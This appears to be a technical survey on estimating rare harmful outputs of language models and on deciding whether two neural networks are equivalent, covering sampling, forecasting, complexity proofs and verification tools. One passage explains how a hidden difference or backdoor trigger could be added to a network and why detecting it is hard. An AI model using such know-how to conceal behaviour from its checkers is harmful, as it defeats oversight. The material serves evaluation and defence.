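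These networks had random weights, and the method doesn't yet work well on trained ones. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make certain higher-order departures from a bell curve important, but the method tracks only the lowest-order ones. A group of units that responds only to a rare trigger might produce such a departure. Wu and colleagues conjecture that calculations of this kind can match any other estimation procedure if they also have a record of how training produced the parameters. They call the conjecture bold, and it is still a research aim for trained networks.

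### Rare answers to the same prompt

Many language models choose their words partly at random, so one safe answer to a prompt doesn't show that the next will be safe. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

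To draw fewer samples, Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling, but over answers instead of prompts. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Pernice and Aranguri report a similar reduction for Qwen 3 4B in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, where they mixed the model's predictions with those of a less safe variant.

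An accurate estimate for one prompt may be far off for a reworded version. When Angell and colleagues reworded requests without trying to trick the models, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability from about one in a million to 0.19. A test set with only one wording of each request could easily miss this variation.

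### Extrapolating from near misses

A test set may contain no failures and still show how close the network came to one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this information to forecast the worst case among many more queries than they tested. For each query, they measure the probability p that the model responds with a certain unwanted behaviour. They convert it to a score,

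ψ = −log(−log p),

and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare each one is. Extending the line gives the score to expect from rarer queries.

Suppose one query in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. On the fitted line, the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, so one query in 10,000 should have a p of at least 10⁻² and one in 100,000 a p of at least 10⁻¹. A test of 1,000 queries would probably produce no failures, but a deployment of 100,000 is forecast to include a query that fails about one time in ten.

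Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts missed by much more than a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because measuring every harmful answer would have taken far more computation.

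The method needs only a continuous score for each input, so one could try it on two networks by scoring how far apart their outputs are. But the experiments covered only single models. Test and deployment queries came from the same distribution, and deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the test.

Even if the distribution doesn't change, the forecast can fail when the test set, by chance, lacks a rare kind of query that appears in deployment. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the forecast on real user prompts that had been marked as toxic. They measured risk as the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast made from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders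 of magnitude too low for 2,050 others.

If scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones, a better method of extrapolating between them will not help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, use the test set to forecast the model's behavior on the deployment set, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a version that changed the model as little as possible cut the error by a factor of 3.2.

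Training a model against a risk score makes a failure easier to predict only if the training inputs include that kind of failure. It can also make the score less trustworthy. For example, a model might learn to reveal a password later in its reply, which a score based on the first word would not detect. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in longer replies from their larger models and found no leaks after training.

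### Training networks to disagree

Disagreement between networks can also be useful, because it marks inputs on which the training data left the answer open. Retraining with new seeds doesn't reliably find such inputs, since all the copies may learn the same shortcut. DivDis, the method in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), instead trains several versions of a classifier to fit the same labelled data while pushing them to make different predictions on unlabelled inputs from the setting where people will use the classifier. Someone then labels a few of those inputs, and the method keeps the version that does best on them.

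On the three-bit data from earlier, one version could learn to output the first bit and another the second. They disagree on the input 100, so one label there is enough to tell them apart. A label on 111 wouldn't help, because both versions output 1.

The unlabelled inputs must include cases where the rules give different outputs. If bits 1 and 2 are equal in all of them, nothing pushes the versions to differ. The right rule must also be among the versions. Suppose the developers want "bit 1 AND bit 2" and label 100 as 0. This label rules out the version that uses bit 1 but leaves the one that uses bit 2, which wrongly outputs 1 on 010.

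### Asking a person when plausible models disagree

A system can keep all the plausible models instead of choosing one, and ask for help when they disagree. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda develop this idea in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) for a program that learns to imitate a human demonstrator. The program assigns weights to many models of the demonstrator and updates them as it observes more actions. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and those ranked above it.

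The program takes each action with the lowest probability that any remaining model assigns to it, and otherwise asks the demonstrator what to do. Suppose two models remain, and one assigns probability 0.9 to the demonstrator turning left and 0.1 to turning right, while the other assigns 0.6 and 0.4. The program turns left with probability 0.6, turns right with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.3. It would never ask if the models agreed completely, and would always ask if one assigned probability 1 to left and the other assigned probability 1 to right.

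If the program keeps the true model of the demonstrator among its candidates, it never chooses an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would, so it never chooses one that the demonstrator would never take. This holds on rare inputs too, and it doesn't require the program to identify which of the remaining models is true.

The guarantee depends on keeping the true model, so α must be small enough not to exclude it. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* recommends setting α a few orders of magnitude below the true model's initial weight, which developers have to estimate.

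A very small α can make the program ask too often. Suppose the initial weights follow the 2^(−K) prior and the demonstrator makes an exception at one input, like the 150-bit one discussed earlier. The program can keep the true model only if α is below about 10⁻⁴⁵. It will then also keep models with similar exceptions at nearly every other input it has not seen. Whenever a new input arrives, one of these models will disagree with the rest, and the program will ask. With a larger α it will ask less often, but it may discard the true model before the exception comes up.

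Deferral also relies on the demonstrator to give the right answer, and the person fooled by the replayed recording in Christiano's example would not give it.

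## Why deciding whether two networks are equivalent is hard

Testing two networks on some inputs leaves the rest unchecked. The parameters determine the output on every input, so one could instead try to decide from the parameters whether the networks are equivalent. For ReLU networks, an algorithm can always do this given enough time. But no known algorithm is fast for every pair of networks, and complexity theory, which studies how the time a problem takes grows with its size, gives strong reasons to doubt that one exists.

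### Proving a difference and proving equivalence

A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves every instance of size n in at most a polynomial number of steps, such as n² or n³. For n = 1,000, n³ is a billion, while the exponential 2ⁿ has 302 digits.

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if the proof is hard to find. Deciding whether two networks differ anywhere is in NP because any input on which they differ is such a proof. We can check it by running both networks on that input. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has such a proof, so deciding whether two networks are equivalent is in coNP.

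Some pairs of equivalent networks have a short proof of equivalence. If two networks differ only in the order of their hidden units, a list of the swaps proves that they are equivalent. But two ReLU networks can compute the same function even when reordering and rescaling hidden units can't turn one into the other, and no known kind of short proof covers every equivalent pair.

An input on which two networks differ proves that they are not equivalent, but inputs are real numbers, and writing one down exactly may take too many digits, or infinitely many. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) therefore uses a different proof, a list of which hidden units are on (have a positive output) and which are off. Once this pattern is fixed, each network is a single linear function, and the inputs that produce the pattern are those that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. A linear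 programming algorithm, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, can then check in polynomial time whether the outputs differ on any of these inputs.

For example, the narrow spike from the first section uses three ReLU units that switch on at 0.3, 0.300001 and 0.300002. The pattern "first unit on, other two off" covers the inputs from just above 0.3 to 0.300001, where the output is 10⁶(x − 0.3). Maximizing this output with a linear program finds the input 0.300001, where the output is 1, which proves that the network differs from one that always outputs 0.

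A well-known proof about a related problem did not account for this complication. The problem is to decide whether a network has an input that meets certain linear constraints and gives an output that meets others. The proof guessed the input itself without showing that a short one exists. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) identified this gap and repaired the proof by guessing the pattern of active units instead.

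An algorithm can also decide equivalence by trying every pattern, and it will always finish. But two networks with 50 hidden units each can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combined patterns, so this is practical only for very small networks.

### Networks with one hidden layer

*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) shows that deciding whether two ReLU networks are exactly equivalent is in P for one hidden layer but coNP-complete for any fixed number of hidden layers from two upwards. A coNP-complete problem is one that is in coNP and into which every other coNP problem can be translated in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for networks with two or more hidden layers therefore exists if and only if P equals NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

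The method for one hidden layer starts by subtracting one network from the other, which gives a network with the units of both. The two are equivalent if this difference network outputs 0 everywhere. Each of its units puts a kink in the function where the unit switches on. The kink is at a point if there is one input, along a line if there are two, and along a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input space if there are more. Only units that switch on along the same surface can cancel each other's kinks, so the algorithm groups the units by surface and checks whether the changes of slope in each group add up to zero. If they don't in any one group, the networks differ. Otherwise, the difference is a linear function plus a constant, and with n inputs it is zero everywhere if it is zero at n + 1 suitably chosen points.

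Suppose the first network computes max(0, x − 1) and the second computes max(0, 1 − x) + max(0, x) − max(0, −x) − 1. Both networks have a kink of size 1 at x = 1, so these kinks cancel when we subtract one network from the other. The second network also has two kinks at x = 0, of sizes 1 and −1, which cancel each other. The difference between the networks is therefore a straight line. It is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1, so it is 0 everywhere and the networks are equivalent.

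This method does not list the function's flat pieces, which would be much harder. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting the pieces exactly is #P-hard even for networks with one hidden layer, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem.

The shortcut fails with a second hidden layer because that layer can apply a ReLU to the whole output of the first. Let f be the output of a network with one hidden layer. Deciding whether f is ever nonzero is easy, by the method above. But Stargalla and colleagues cite an earlier result that deciding whether f is ever positive is NP-complete. Adding one unit that computes max(0, f) gives a network with two hidden layers whose output is nonzero exactly where f is positive. Deciding whether a network with two hidden layers is ever nonzero is therefore at least as hard.

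### From a logical formula to a network

Stargalla and colleagues also give a direct proof, which starts from the satisfiability problem (SAT). A SAT formula consists of clauses, such as "x₁ or not x₂", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. SAT is NP-complete, so a fast way to solve it would give a fast way to solve every problem in NP.

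The proof builds a network with one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The inputs can be any real numbers, but only the corners of the cube, where every input is 0 or 1, represent truth assignments.

The network has one unit for each clause, which outputs max(0, 1 − s), where s is the sum of the clause's terms, with x for a plain variable and 1 − x for a negated one. At a corner, s is the number of true terms, so the unit outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Adding these outputs gives the number of false clauses.

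The clause units alone can give the wrong result at inputs that are not corners. For example, no assignment satisfies all four of the clauses "x₁ or x₂", "x₁ or not x₂", "not x₁ or x₂" and "not x₁ or not x₂". But at the input (½, ½), every clause has s = 1, so no clause unit detects a violation. The network therefore also adds a penalty based on how far each input is from the nearer of 0 and 1. Four ReLU units per variable are enough to compute it.

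**A threshold.** The second hidden layer has one unit, which computes

f(x) = max(0, δ − total distance − total clause violation), with δ = 1/(n + 1),

where n is the number of variables.

At a corner that satisfies the formula, the distance and the violation are both 0, so the network outputs δ. If any input is δ or more away from both 0 and 1, the distance alone makes the output 0. The remaining points lie in small boxes around the corners. Near a corner that makes some clause false, each of that clause's terms is at most δ. The clause has at most n terms, so its s is at most nδ. Its unit therefore outputs at least 1 − nδ = δ, and the network outputs 0.

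The network's output is therefore nonzero somewhere if and only if the formula has a solution, and only in tiny boxes around the satisfying assignments. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the network has only 4n + m units in its first hidden layer and one in its second, so it can be built quickly. A fast method for deciding whether this network is equivalent to one that always outputs 0 would then give a fast method for solving SAT. Adding layers that just pass the value along extends the result to any larger fixed depth.

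An earlier reduction by Wang needed more layers as the number of variables grew, because its network computed the minimum of n + 1 terms. Sälzer and Lange also had to fix how the older proof forced real-valued inputs to act like true and false.

### A formula with two variables

Stargalla and colleagues illustrate the construction with the formula "not x₁, and (x₁ or x₂)". Its only solution is x₁ false and x₂ true, which is the corner (0, 1). With two variables, δ is 1/3 and the network computes

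f(x) = max(0, 1/3 − total distance − max(0, x₁) − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂)).

| Input | Total distance | Violation of "not x₁" | Violation of "x₁ or x₂" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (½, ½) | 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.033 |

All the inputs with a nonzero output lie within 1/3 of (0, 1) in each coordinate. They form an irregular patch that covers about 3.7% of the square from −1/3 to 4/3 in each direction, which contains the boxes around all four corners of the unit square. If we tested a hundred random inputs from this larger square, at least one would land in the patch about 98% of the time.

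### A formula with twenty variables

Suppose a formula has 20 variables and exactly one satisfying assignment. Then δ is 1/21, so the box around that assignment is 2/21 wide in each direction, while the cube that contains all the boxes is 23/21 wide. The box fills a fraction (2/23)²⁰ of the cube, or about 6 parts in 10²². At a billion random tests a second, it would take about 52,000 years on average to land in the box once. Most of the box also gives an output of 0, because the output is nonzero only where the distances in all 20 directions add up to less than δ. The fraction of the cube with a nonzero output is therefore smaller by a further factor of at least 20!, which makes it at most about 2.5 parts in 10⁴⁰.

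The network is therefore not equivalent to the zero network, but the two disagree at a rate far below any 3/n bound that random tests could reach. As with the spike, a larger last weight would raise the peak without widening the box.

Someone who knew how the network was built would test only the corners. With 20 variables there are about a million corners, and a computer can check them all in moments. But each extra variable doubles the number, so with 100 variables there are about 10³⁰, too many to check. Algorithms for SAT can often do far better than checking every corner, but no known algorithm is fast for every formula.

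### Adding a hidden difference to an ordinary network

For every large trained network, there are others that differ from it by relatively few units and are hard to compare with it. Given any trained network M with two hidden layers, we can add the units built from a formula and add their output to M's. The enlarged network is equivalent to M if and only if the formula has no solution. For a formula with 20 variables and 90 clauses, this takes 171 extra units.

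Training is unlikely to produce such an addition, for the same reason that it rarely builds exceptions at unseen inputs, but someone could deliberately add one to hide a difference. Finding such additions may be even harder than deciding equivalence. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies the detection of backdoor triggers, which are input patterns that set off hidden behaviour. It proves that one version of the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class of questions of the form "is there an A that works for every B?". Even if we could quickly check whether a given A works, we would still have to search for one. The paper also proves that non-interference, which requires that certain inputs never affect the output, has the same complexity as equivalence.

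The reduction also shows that a simple function can be hard to recognize from a network's parameters. If the formula has no solution, the network built from it computes the constant function 0, which is as simple as a function can be, even though its parameters encode a complicated formula. Deciding whether a network computes the constant function 0 is therefore coNP-complete.

Wurm studies a more general question, whether a network is already the smallest one that computes its function. Proving this requires showing that every smaller network differs from it on some input. A network may not be the smallest even if deleting any of its hidden units would change the function. In Wurm's example, a network computes x as max(0, x) − max(0, −x). Deleting either hidden unit, or both, changes the function, but if units without a ReLU are also allowed, a network with no hidden units can compute it.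 Wurm places the problem in a class one level above coNP and leaves open whether it is among the hardest problems in that class.

### Hard problems with a single input

The formula networks are shallow but have many inputs. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves hardness for the opposite shape, a deep network with a single input between 0 and 1 and at most three units per layer. The difficulty comes from depth, because each layer can fold the input range and double the number of pieces. Deciding whether such a network stays within ½ of zero on a certain finite set of points is already coNP-complete. Evaluating the network at any one point is quick, but the number of points grows exponentially with the number of digits used to write them.

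In the same construction, counting exactly how many of the points give an output of zero is #P-complete, so computing the exact rate at which such a network disagrees with the zero network is hard too. Random tests avoid this difficulty because they only estimate the rate.

### Approximate equivalence and equal labels

The problem stays hard even if we allow a small tolerance ε. The formula network's output is either 0 everywhere or peaks at exactly δ. Multiplying the last weight by 2ε/δ changes that peak to 2ε, so the network is ε-equivalent to the zero network if and only if the formula has no solution.

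*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* had already proved in 2021 that ε-equivalence is coNP-complete. The proof starts from the problem that Sälzer and Lange studied, deciding whether any input to a network satisfies a list of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. It builds a second network that copies the first and adds a bump that reaches ε exactly where all the constraints hold. The two networks therefore violate ε-equivalence if and only if such an input exists.

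The hardness part of that proof was sound, but the part that placed the problem in coNP used an input as the short proof of a difference, so it had the gap described earlier. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) point this out in *Revisiting Differential Verification* and explain how to fix it by guessing which units are on in each network and then solving a linear program for the largest difference in their outputs.

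They also prove that deciding whether two classifiers give the same top label on every input is coNP-complete. The formula network f again shows why. Suppose classifier A always gives its two labels the scores δ/2 and 0, while classifier B gives them δ/2 and f(x). A always chooses the first label. B does too if the formula has no solution, but if there is a solution, B chooses the second label near it.

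Teuber and colleagues use a different method, which has to handle ties between scores. A linear program can check whether one score is at least as large as another, but a change of label requires a strictly larger score. They therefore add a variable that measures the slack in the constraints and maximize it. If the maximum is above zero, some input meets all the constraints strictly.

In the worst case, comparing two networks' labels is as hard as comparing their scores, up to a polynomial factor. Changing the tolerance also changes the worst-case difficulty by at most a polynomial factor, as long as the tolerance stays smaller than the largest difference the networks could have.

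### The refuted hypothesis

coNP-completeness doesn't determine how long an equivalence check must take. If P differs from NP, the worst-case time grows faster than any polynomial, but it could still grow much more slowly than 2ⁿ. Stargalla and colleagues therefore added a stronger bound, which relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). This hypothesis, due to Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, concerns 3-SAT, the version of SAT with at most three terms per clause. It held that no algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem with n variables in 2^o(n) steps, where o(n) stands for any exponent that grows more slowly than n. An algorithm that took 2^√n steps would have violated it. For 10,000 variables, that is 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

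A formula with n variables becomes a network with n inputs, so under the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), no algorithm can decide in 2^o(n) steps whether a network with two or more hidden layers has more than one flat piece. The same reasoning applies to deciding whether two networks are equivalent. Stargalla and colleagues also derived a bound based on the network's size in bits. That size is roughly n² when the number of clauses is proportional to n, so the exponent in the running time must grow at least as fast as the square root of the network's size.

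In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted ETH. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm that even counts the satisfying assignments in 2^o(n) steps. Its proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

The exponential lower bound for networks might still be true, but it therefore needs a different proof. Other results have the same problem. In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) studied whether a layer of m ReLU units ever gives two different inputs the same output. They used ETH to argue that a known method taking about 2^m steps was essentially the best possible. That argument no longer works, but their proof that the problem is coNP-complete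 does not use ETH.

Deciding equivalence is still coNP-complete, because the proof needs only a polynomial-time translation from formulas to networks, and that translation remains valid. P versus NP is also still open. If P equalled NP, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) would be false, but the reverse does not follow. For example, a 3SAT algorithm that took 2^(n/log n) time on formulas with n variables would refute ETH without showing that P equals NP, because 2^(n/log n) grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for any fixed c above zero but much faster than any polynomial.

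The refutation also does not automatically give a faster way to compare networks. To use the new algorithm, we must first translate the comparison into a 3-SAT formula, which may have many more variables than the network has units. If a network with s units required s² variables, an algorithm whose exponent grew slightly more slowly than s² could still be far slower than trying all 2^s patterns.

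OpenAI's new algorithm saves no time on formulas of any realistic size. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used OpenAI's own settings to calculate that the version attaining the main bound still tries every assignment on any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

### Networks that can run without limit

The discussion so far covers networks that process an input in a fixed number of steps. For systems that may run for any number of steps, equivalence can be undecidable, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, even with unlimited time.

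The best-known undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. For any program A, we can build a program B that takes a number t, runs A for t steps, and outputs 1 if A has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. B always finishes, and it is equivalent to a program that always outputs 0 if and only if A never stops. An algorithm that decided equivalence could therefore solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends this undecidability to every property of the function a program computes, except properties that all such functions have or that none has.

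As in the argument about formulas, the question is whether something that looks like the zero function is zero everywhere, and a difference is easier to confirm than its absence. If A stops after 10¹² steps, running B on that number proves that B is not the zero function. But if A never stops, B outputs 0 in every test, and no number of tests can rule out a 1 on a larger input.

The argument applies to any kind of network that can run every computer program. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the 1990s that recurrent networks can do this if their numbers have unlimited precision and they can run for as long as necessary. Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved in 2019 that transformers can too, given unlimited precision and unlimited output steps. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) gives a construction that uses a very small network, with only four units per layer, and feeds its output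 back in as input. So for each of these classes, no algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of networks.

Real networks run on computers with finite memory, so their equivalence is technically decidable. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, so comparing two models' outputs on all of them is possible only in theory. Each comparison may also take a long time if the models can generate long chains of intermediate text before answering.

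Even for networks that take a fixed number of steps, it may be impossible to decide equivalence exactly if they use curved activation functions and exact real numbers. Wurm notes that verification with a function like the exponential might be as hard as a problem Alfred Tarski posed about real numbers and exponentials, and nobody knows whether that problem is decidable. Transformers normally use exponentials to compute how much weight to give each token. This difficulty doesn't arise if the network is defined by the rounded arithmetic a computer performs, because there are then finitely many inputs.

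### Worst cases and trained networks

A proof that a problem is coNP-complete only has to show that some cases are hard. Stargalla and colleagues' networks have weights of 0, ±1 and ±2 arranged to represent a formula. No one trained these networks, and the proof gives no reason to think that training would produce similar ones. For comparison, SAT is NP-complete, but programs routinely solve formulas from chip design and scheduling with many thousands of variables, though they fail on some much smaller formulas.

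Some large families of networks are known to be easy to compare. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a polynomial-time equivalence test for networks with two hidden layers, provided they have a particular "bottleneck" shape and their parameters are generic, meaning free of coincidences such as two weights that cancel exactly. Parameters that start from random values would normally avoid such coincidences. Without either condition, the problem is coNP-hard again.

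Deciding equivalence is probably still hard for some network shapes when the parameters are generic. The same paper notes that every parameter setting has generic ones arbitrarily close to it, and takes this as strong evidence that the problem stays hard for networks without the bottleneck shape. For ε-equivalence, adding a tiny random amount to every weight in the formula network changes its output only slightly on the cube, so a peak of height δ stays close to δ and an output of 0 stays close to 0. With a tolerance of δ/2, deciding whether the altered network is ε-equivalent to zero on the cube therefore still decides whether the formula has a solution.

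It is therefore unknown whether equivalence is usually hard to decide for two networks from separate training runs. The theorems do not prove that it is, and the evidence that training favours simple functions does not rule it out, because a network can compute a simple function in a way that is hard to recognise.

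## What equivalence checkers can prove in practice

Deciding equivalence is coNP-complete for ReLU networks with at least two hidden layers, so every known checker may run out of time. They often finish on small networks, and a proof covers every input in the chosen region, including inputs too rare for random tests to find. Researchers built most of these tools to compare a network with a compressed copy of itself. The tools are less useful for networks from separate training runs, which usually aren't equivalent.

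### Bounding the difference

A checker feeds the same input to both networks and subtracts one output from the other. The user chooses a region of inputs and a tolerance ε. The checker calculates an upper bound on the size of the difference across the region. If the bound is at most ε, the networks are ε-equivalent there. If it is larger, the networks may differ by more than ε somewhere in the region, or the bound may be too loose. The checker tries some actual inputs, and if none of them is a counterexample, it splits the region and repeats the calculation on each part. It stops when it has a proof for every part, when it finds an input on which the outputs differ by more than ε, or when it runs out of time.

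Suppose a network computes max(0, x) and its compressed copy computes max(0, 0.98x), for x between −1 and 1, with a tolerance of ε = 0.1. The outputs never differ by more than 0.02. But if the checker bounds each network separately, it gets outputs between 0 and 1 for the original and between 0 and 0.98 for the copy. These bounds allow a difference of 1 because they don't account for both networks receiving the same input. The checker can still prove equivalence by repeatedly halving the input range wherever the bounds are too loose, which produces 17 parts, one for the negative inputs and 16 for the positive ones. If a network had five inputs and each needed 17 parts, there would be about 1.4 million combinations to check.

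Modern checkers lose less information because they describe each unit by a linear formula in the inputs plus an error term. The formula is exact when the unit is always on or always off in the region. In the example, one split at x = 0 is therefore enough. Larger networks have many units that switch on and off at different places, and the error terms add up across layers.

### Solvers, paths and differences

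The tool MILPEquiv uses a general-purpose solver to search for the input on which two networks' outputs differ most. It writes both networks as a single list of linear constraints, with a variable for each ReLU unit that is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on. The networks can have different numbers of layers and units, but each additional unit can double the number of on-off combinations. MILPEquiv worked well on a pair of digit classifiers with 64 input pixels and 84 ReLU units in total.

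*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* instead runs whole regions of inputs through the first network and then the second. Wherever a unit switches on or off inside a region, the algorithm cuts the region in two. Both networks are linear on each final piece, so a linear program can find the largest difference there. Finding the narrow spike from the first section would take only three cuts, one for each extra unit, while ten thousand random tests would probably miss it.

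Larger networks can need exponentially many cuts, so the paper's tool, NNEquiv, approximates some units and cuts only where the approximation is too loose. On nine pairs of networks, this reduced the total time from about 15 hours to 26 minutes. The time depended heavily on how the tool chose when to approximate. With one rule, the tool took more than five hours, while a simulated run that always made the right choice took less than 11 minutes.

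Four of the nine pairs came from ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that take five numbers as input and advise pilots how to avoid collisions. NNEquiv proved these pairs equivalent to within 0.05 in 85 to 327 seconds. MILPEquiv took 320 seconds on one pair and exceeded the three-hour limit on the other three. The remaining five pairs were digit classifiers with 64 inputs, and MILPEquiv was faster on four of them.

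A third approach, differential verification, makes use of the fact that a compressed copy has nearly the same weights as the original. Its early tools, ReluDiff and NeuroDiff, bound the gap between matching units at every layer. In the example above, the sums inside the two units differ by 0.02x, which is never more than 0.02 in size. Applying ReLU to two numbers cannot move them further apart, so the outputs also differ by at most 0.02, and the proof needs no splitting at all. In a deeper network, the gap d between matching units becomes, before the next ReLU,

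W₁d + (W₁ − W₂)h₂ + (b₁ − b₂),

where W₁ and W₂ are the two networks' weights, b₁ and b₂ are their biases, and h₂ holds the outputs of the second network's units. The first term carries the existing gap forward, and the others add the effect of the changed weights and biases.

This works much less well when the weights differ more. ReluDiff quickly verified copies of ACAS Xu networks whose weights had been cut from 32 to 16 bits, which changed each weight by about 0.00009 on average. For retrained copies, whose weights changed by 0.48 on average, it was slower than NNEquiv and timed out at tight tolerances.

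Differential verification also depends on correctly matching the units of one network to those of the other. If two equivalent networks have their hidden units in different orders, comparing units by position gives a large gap. Someone would have to find the right order before the method could help.

### How many comparisons a checker can settle

Teuber and colleagues improved differential verification in a tool called VeryDiff and tested it on networks that they or others had pruned by removing some units or weights. The first three rows below are for ε-equivalence, and the last is for a weaker property explained after the table.

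| Original and copy | Comparisons | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 5–30% of units removed | 306 | 150 | 153 | 3 |
| Digit classifier, 5% of units removed | 701 | 352 | 62 | 287 |
| Digit classifiers, 21% or 51% of weights removed, then retrained | 3,200 | 484 | 310 | 2,406 |
| Particle classifiers, 10–50% of units removed, then retrained | 1,600 | 77 | 1,427 | 96 |

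VeryDiff settled almost every ACAS Xu comparison, but only about a quarter of those between digit classifiers and their retrained copies. It had two minutes per comparison (ten for the particle classifiers) on one thread of an ordinary desktop processor, so it could probably settle some of the rest with more computing power. The general-purpose verifier α,β-CROWN proved equivalence in fewer comparisons in the first two rows, 121 and 175, but found more counterexamples for the digit classifiers, 110 to VeryDiff's 62. Teuber and colleagues suspect it found more because it first tries inputs designed to make the networks fail.

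Each proof for a digit classifier covers only variations of one picture. Some comparisons let every pixel change by at most 3 to 6 grey levels, while others let 15 to 24 chosen pixels take any value and kept the rest fixed. Even a limit of 6 levels allows each of the 784 pixels at most 13 of its 256 possible values, so the proof covers only about one in 10¹⁰¹⁵ of all possible pictures. Most possible pictures are meaningless noise, but the proof also leaves out nearly every other handwritten digit.

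To cover larger regions, Teuber and colleagues weakened the property so that the copy must choose the same label as the original only where the original's confidence is at least some threshold δ. If δ is 0.9, the original's top score on these inputs is at least ln 9, or about 2.2, above every other score. If the checker proves that no score differs by more than 1 between the two networks, that lead is at most 2 smaller in the copy, so the label stays the same.

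Without a confidence threshold, the original network's two highest scores may be almost equal, so even a tiny difference between the networks can change the label. Tracking differences then helps little, and VeryDiff proved equivalence in slightly fewer of these comparisons when it tracked differences than when it didn't.

The comparisons between particle classifiers and their copies covered wide ranges of every input, and the weaker property still failed in 89% of them. Some copies were poor, with accuracy down from about 75% to 35%. For one of the better copies, from a network with two layers of 20 units, VeryDiff proved in 300 seconds that it matched the original wherever the original was at least 90% confident. Tracking differences gave smaller speedups as the weights moved further apart and when the networks had four hidden layers instead of two.

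Equivalence checkers can also make mistakes. In 13 cases, the verifier Marabou returned a false counterexample for a pair of networks that all the other tools had proved equivalent. Running both networks on the supposed counterexample exposes this kind of mistake, but a false proof is harder to notice. Teuber and colleagues also point out that the available checkers have no principled way to account for computers' rounding errors. Their proofs assume exact arithmetic, so a deployed network could deviate slightly from what was proved.

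### Certificates for compressed copies

Requiring agreement on every input may reject a copy that is good enough in practice. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) gives the example of two copies that both fail this strict test, one deviating too much on 0.5% of inputs and the other on 10%. Its method certifies that the outputs differ by at most ε on at least a fraction γ of an input region. It also handles pruned networks by replacing each removed unit with one that always outputs zero, so that the remaining units still line up.

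SimCert first finds linear limits on the difference between two networks' outputs, then uses a probability inequality to turn them into a guarantee. In one example, Li and colleagues draw a single input x uniformly from −1 to 1, with limits of 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40, and ask how often the difference stays within 0.5. The inequality used in earlier work guarantees only that this happens at least 13.9% of the time. Their inequality also accounts for how little the difference varies, which raises the guarantee to 23.6%. Both figures are very cautious, because the limits allow a violation only when x is below about −0.56, so the difference stays within 0.5 at least 78% of the time. Calculating this directly is much harder when a network has hundreds of inputs.

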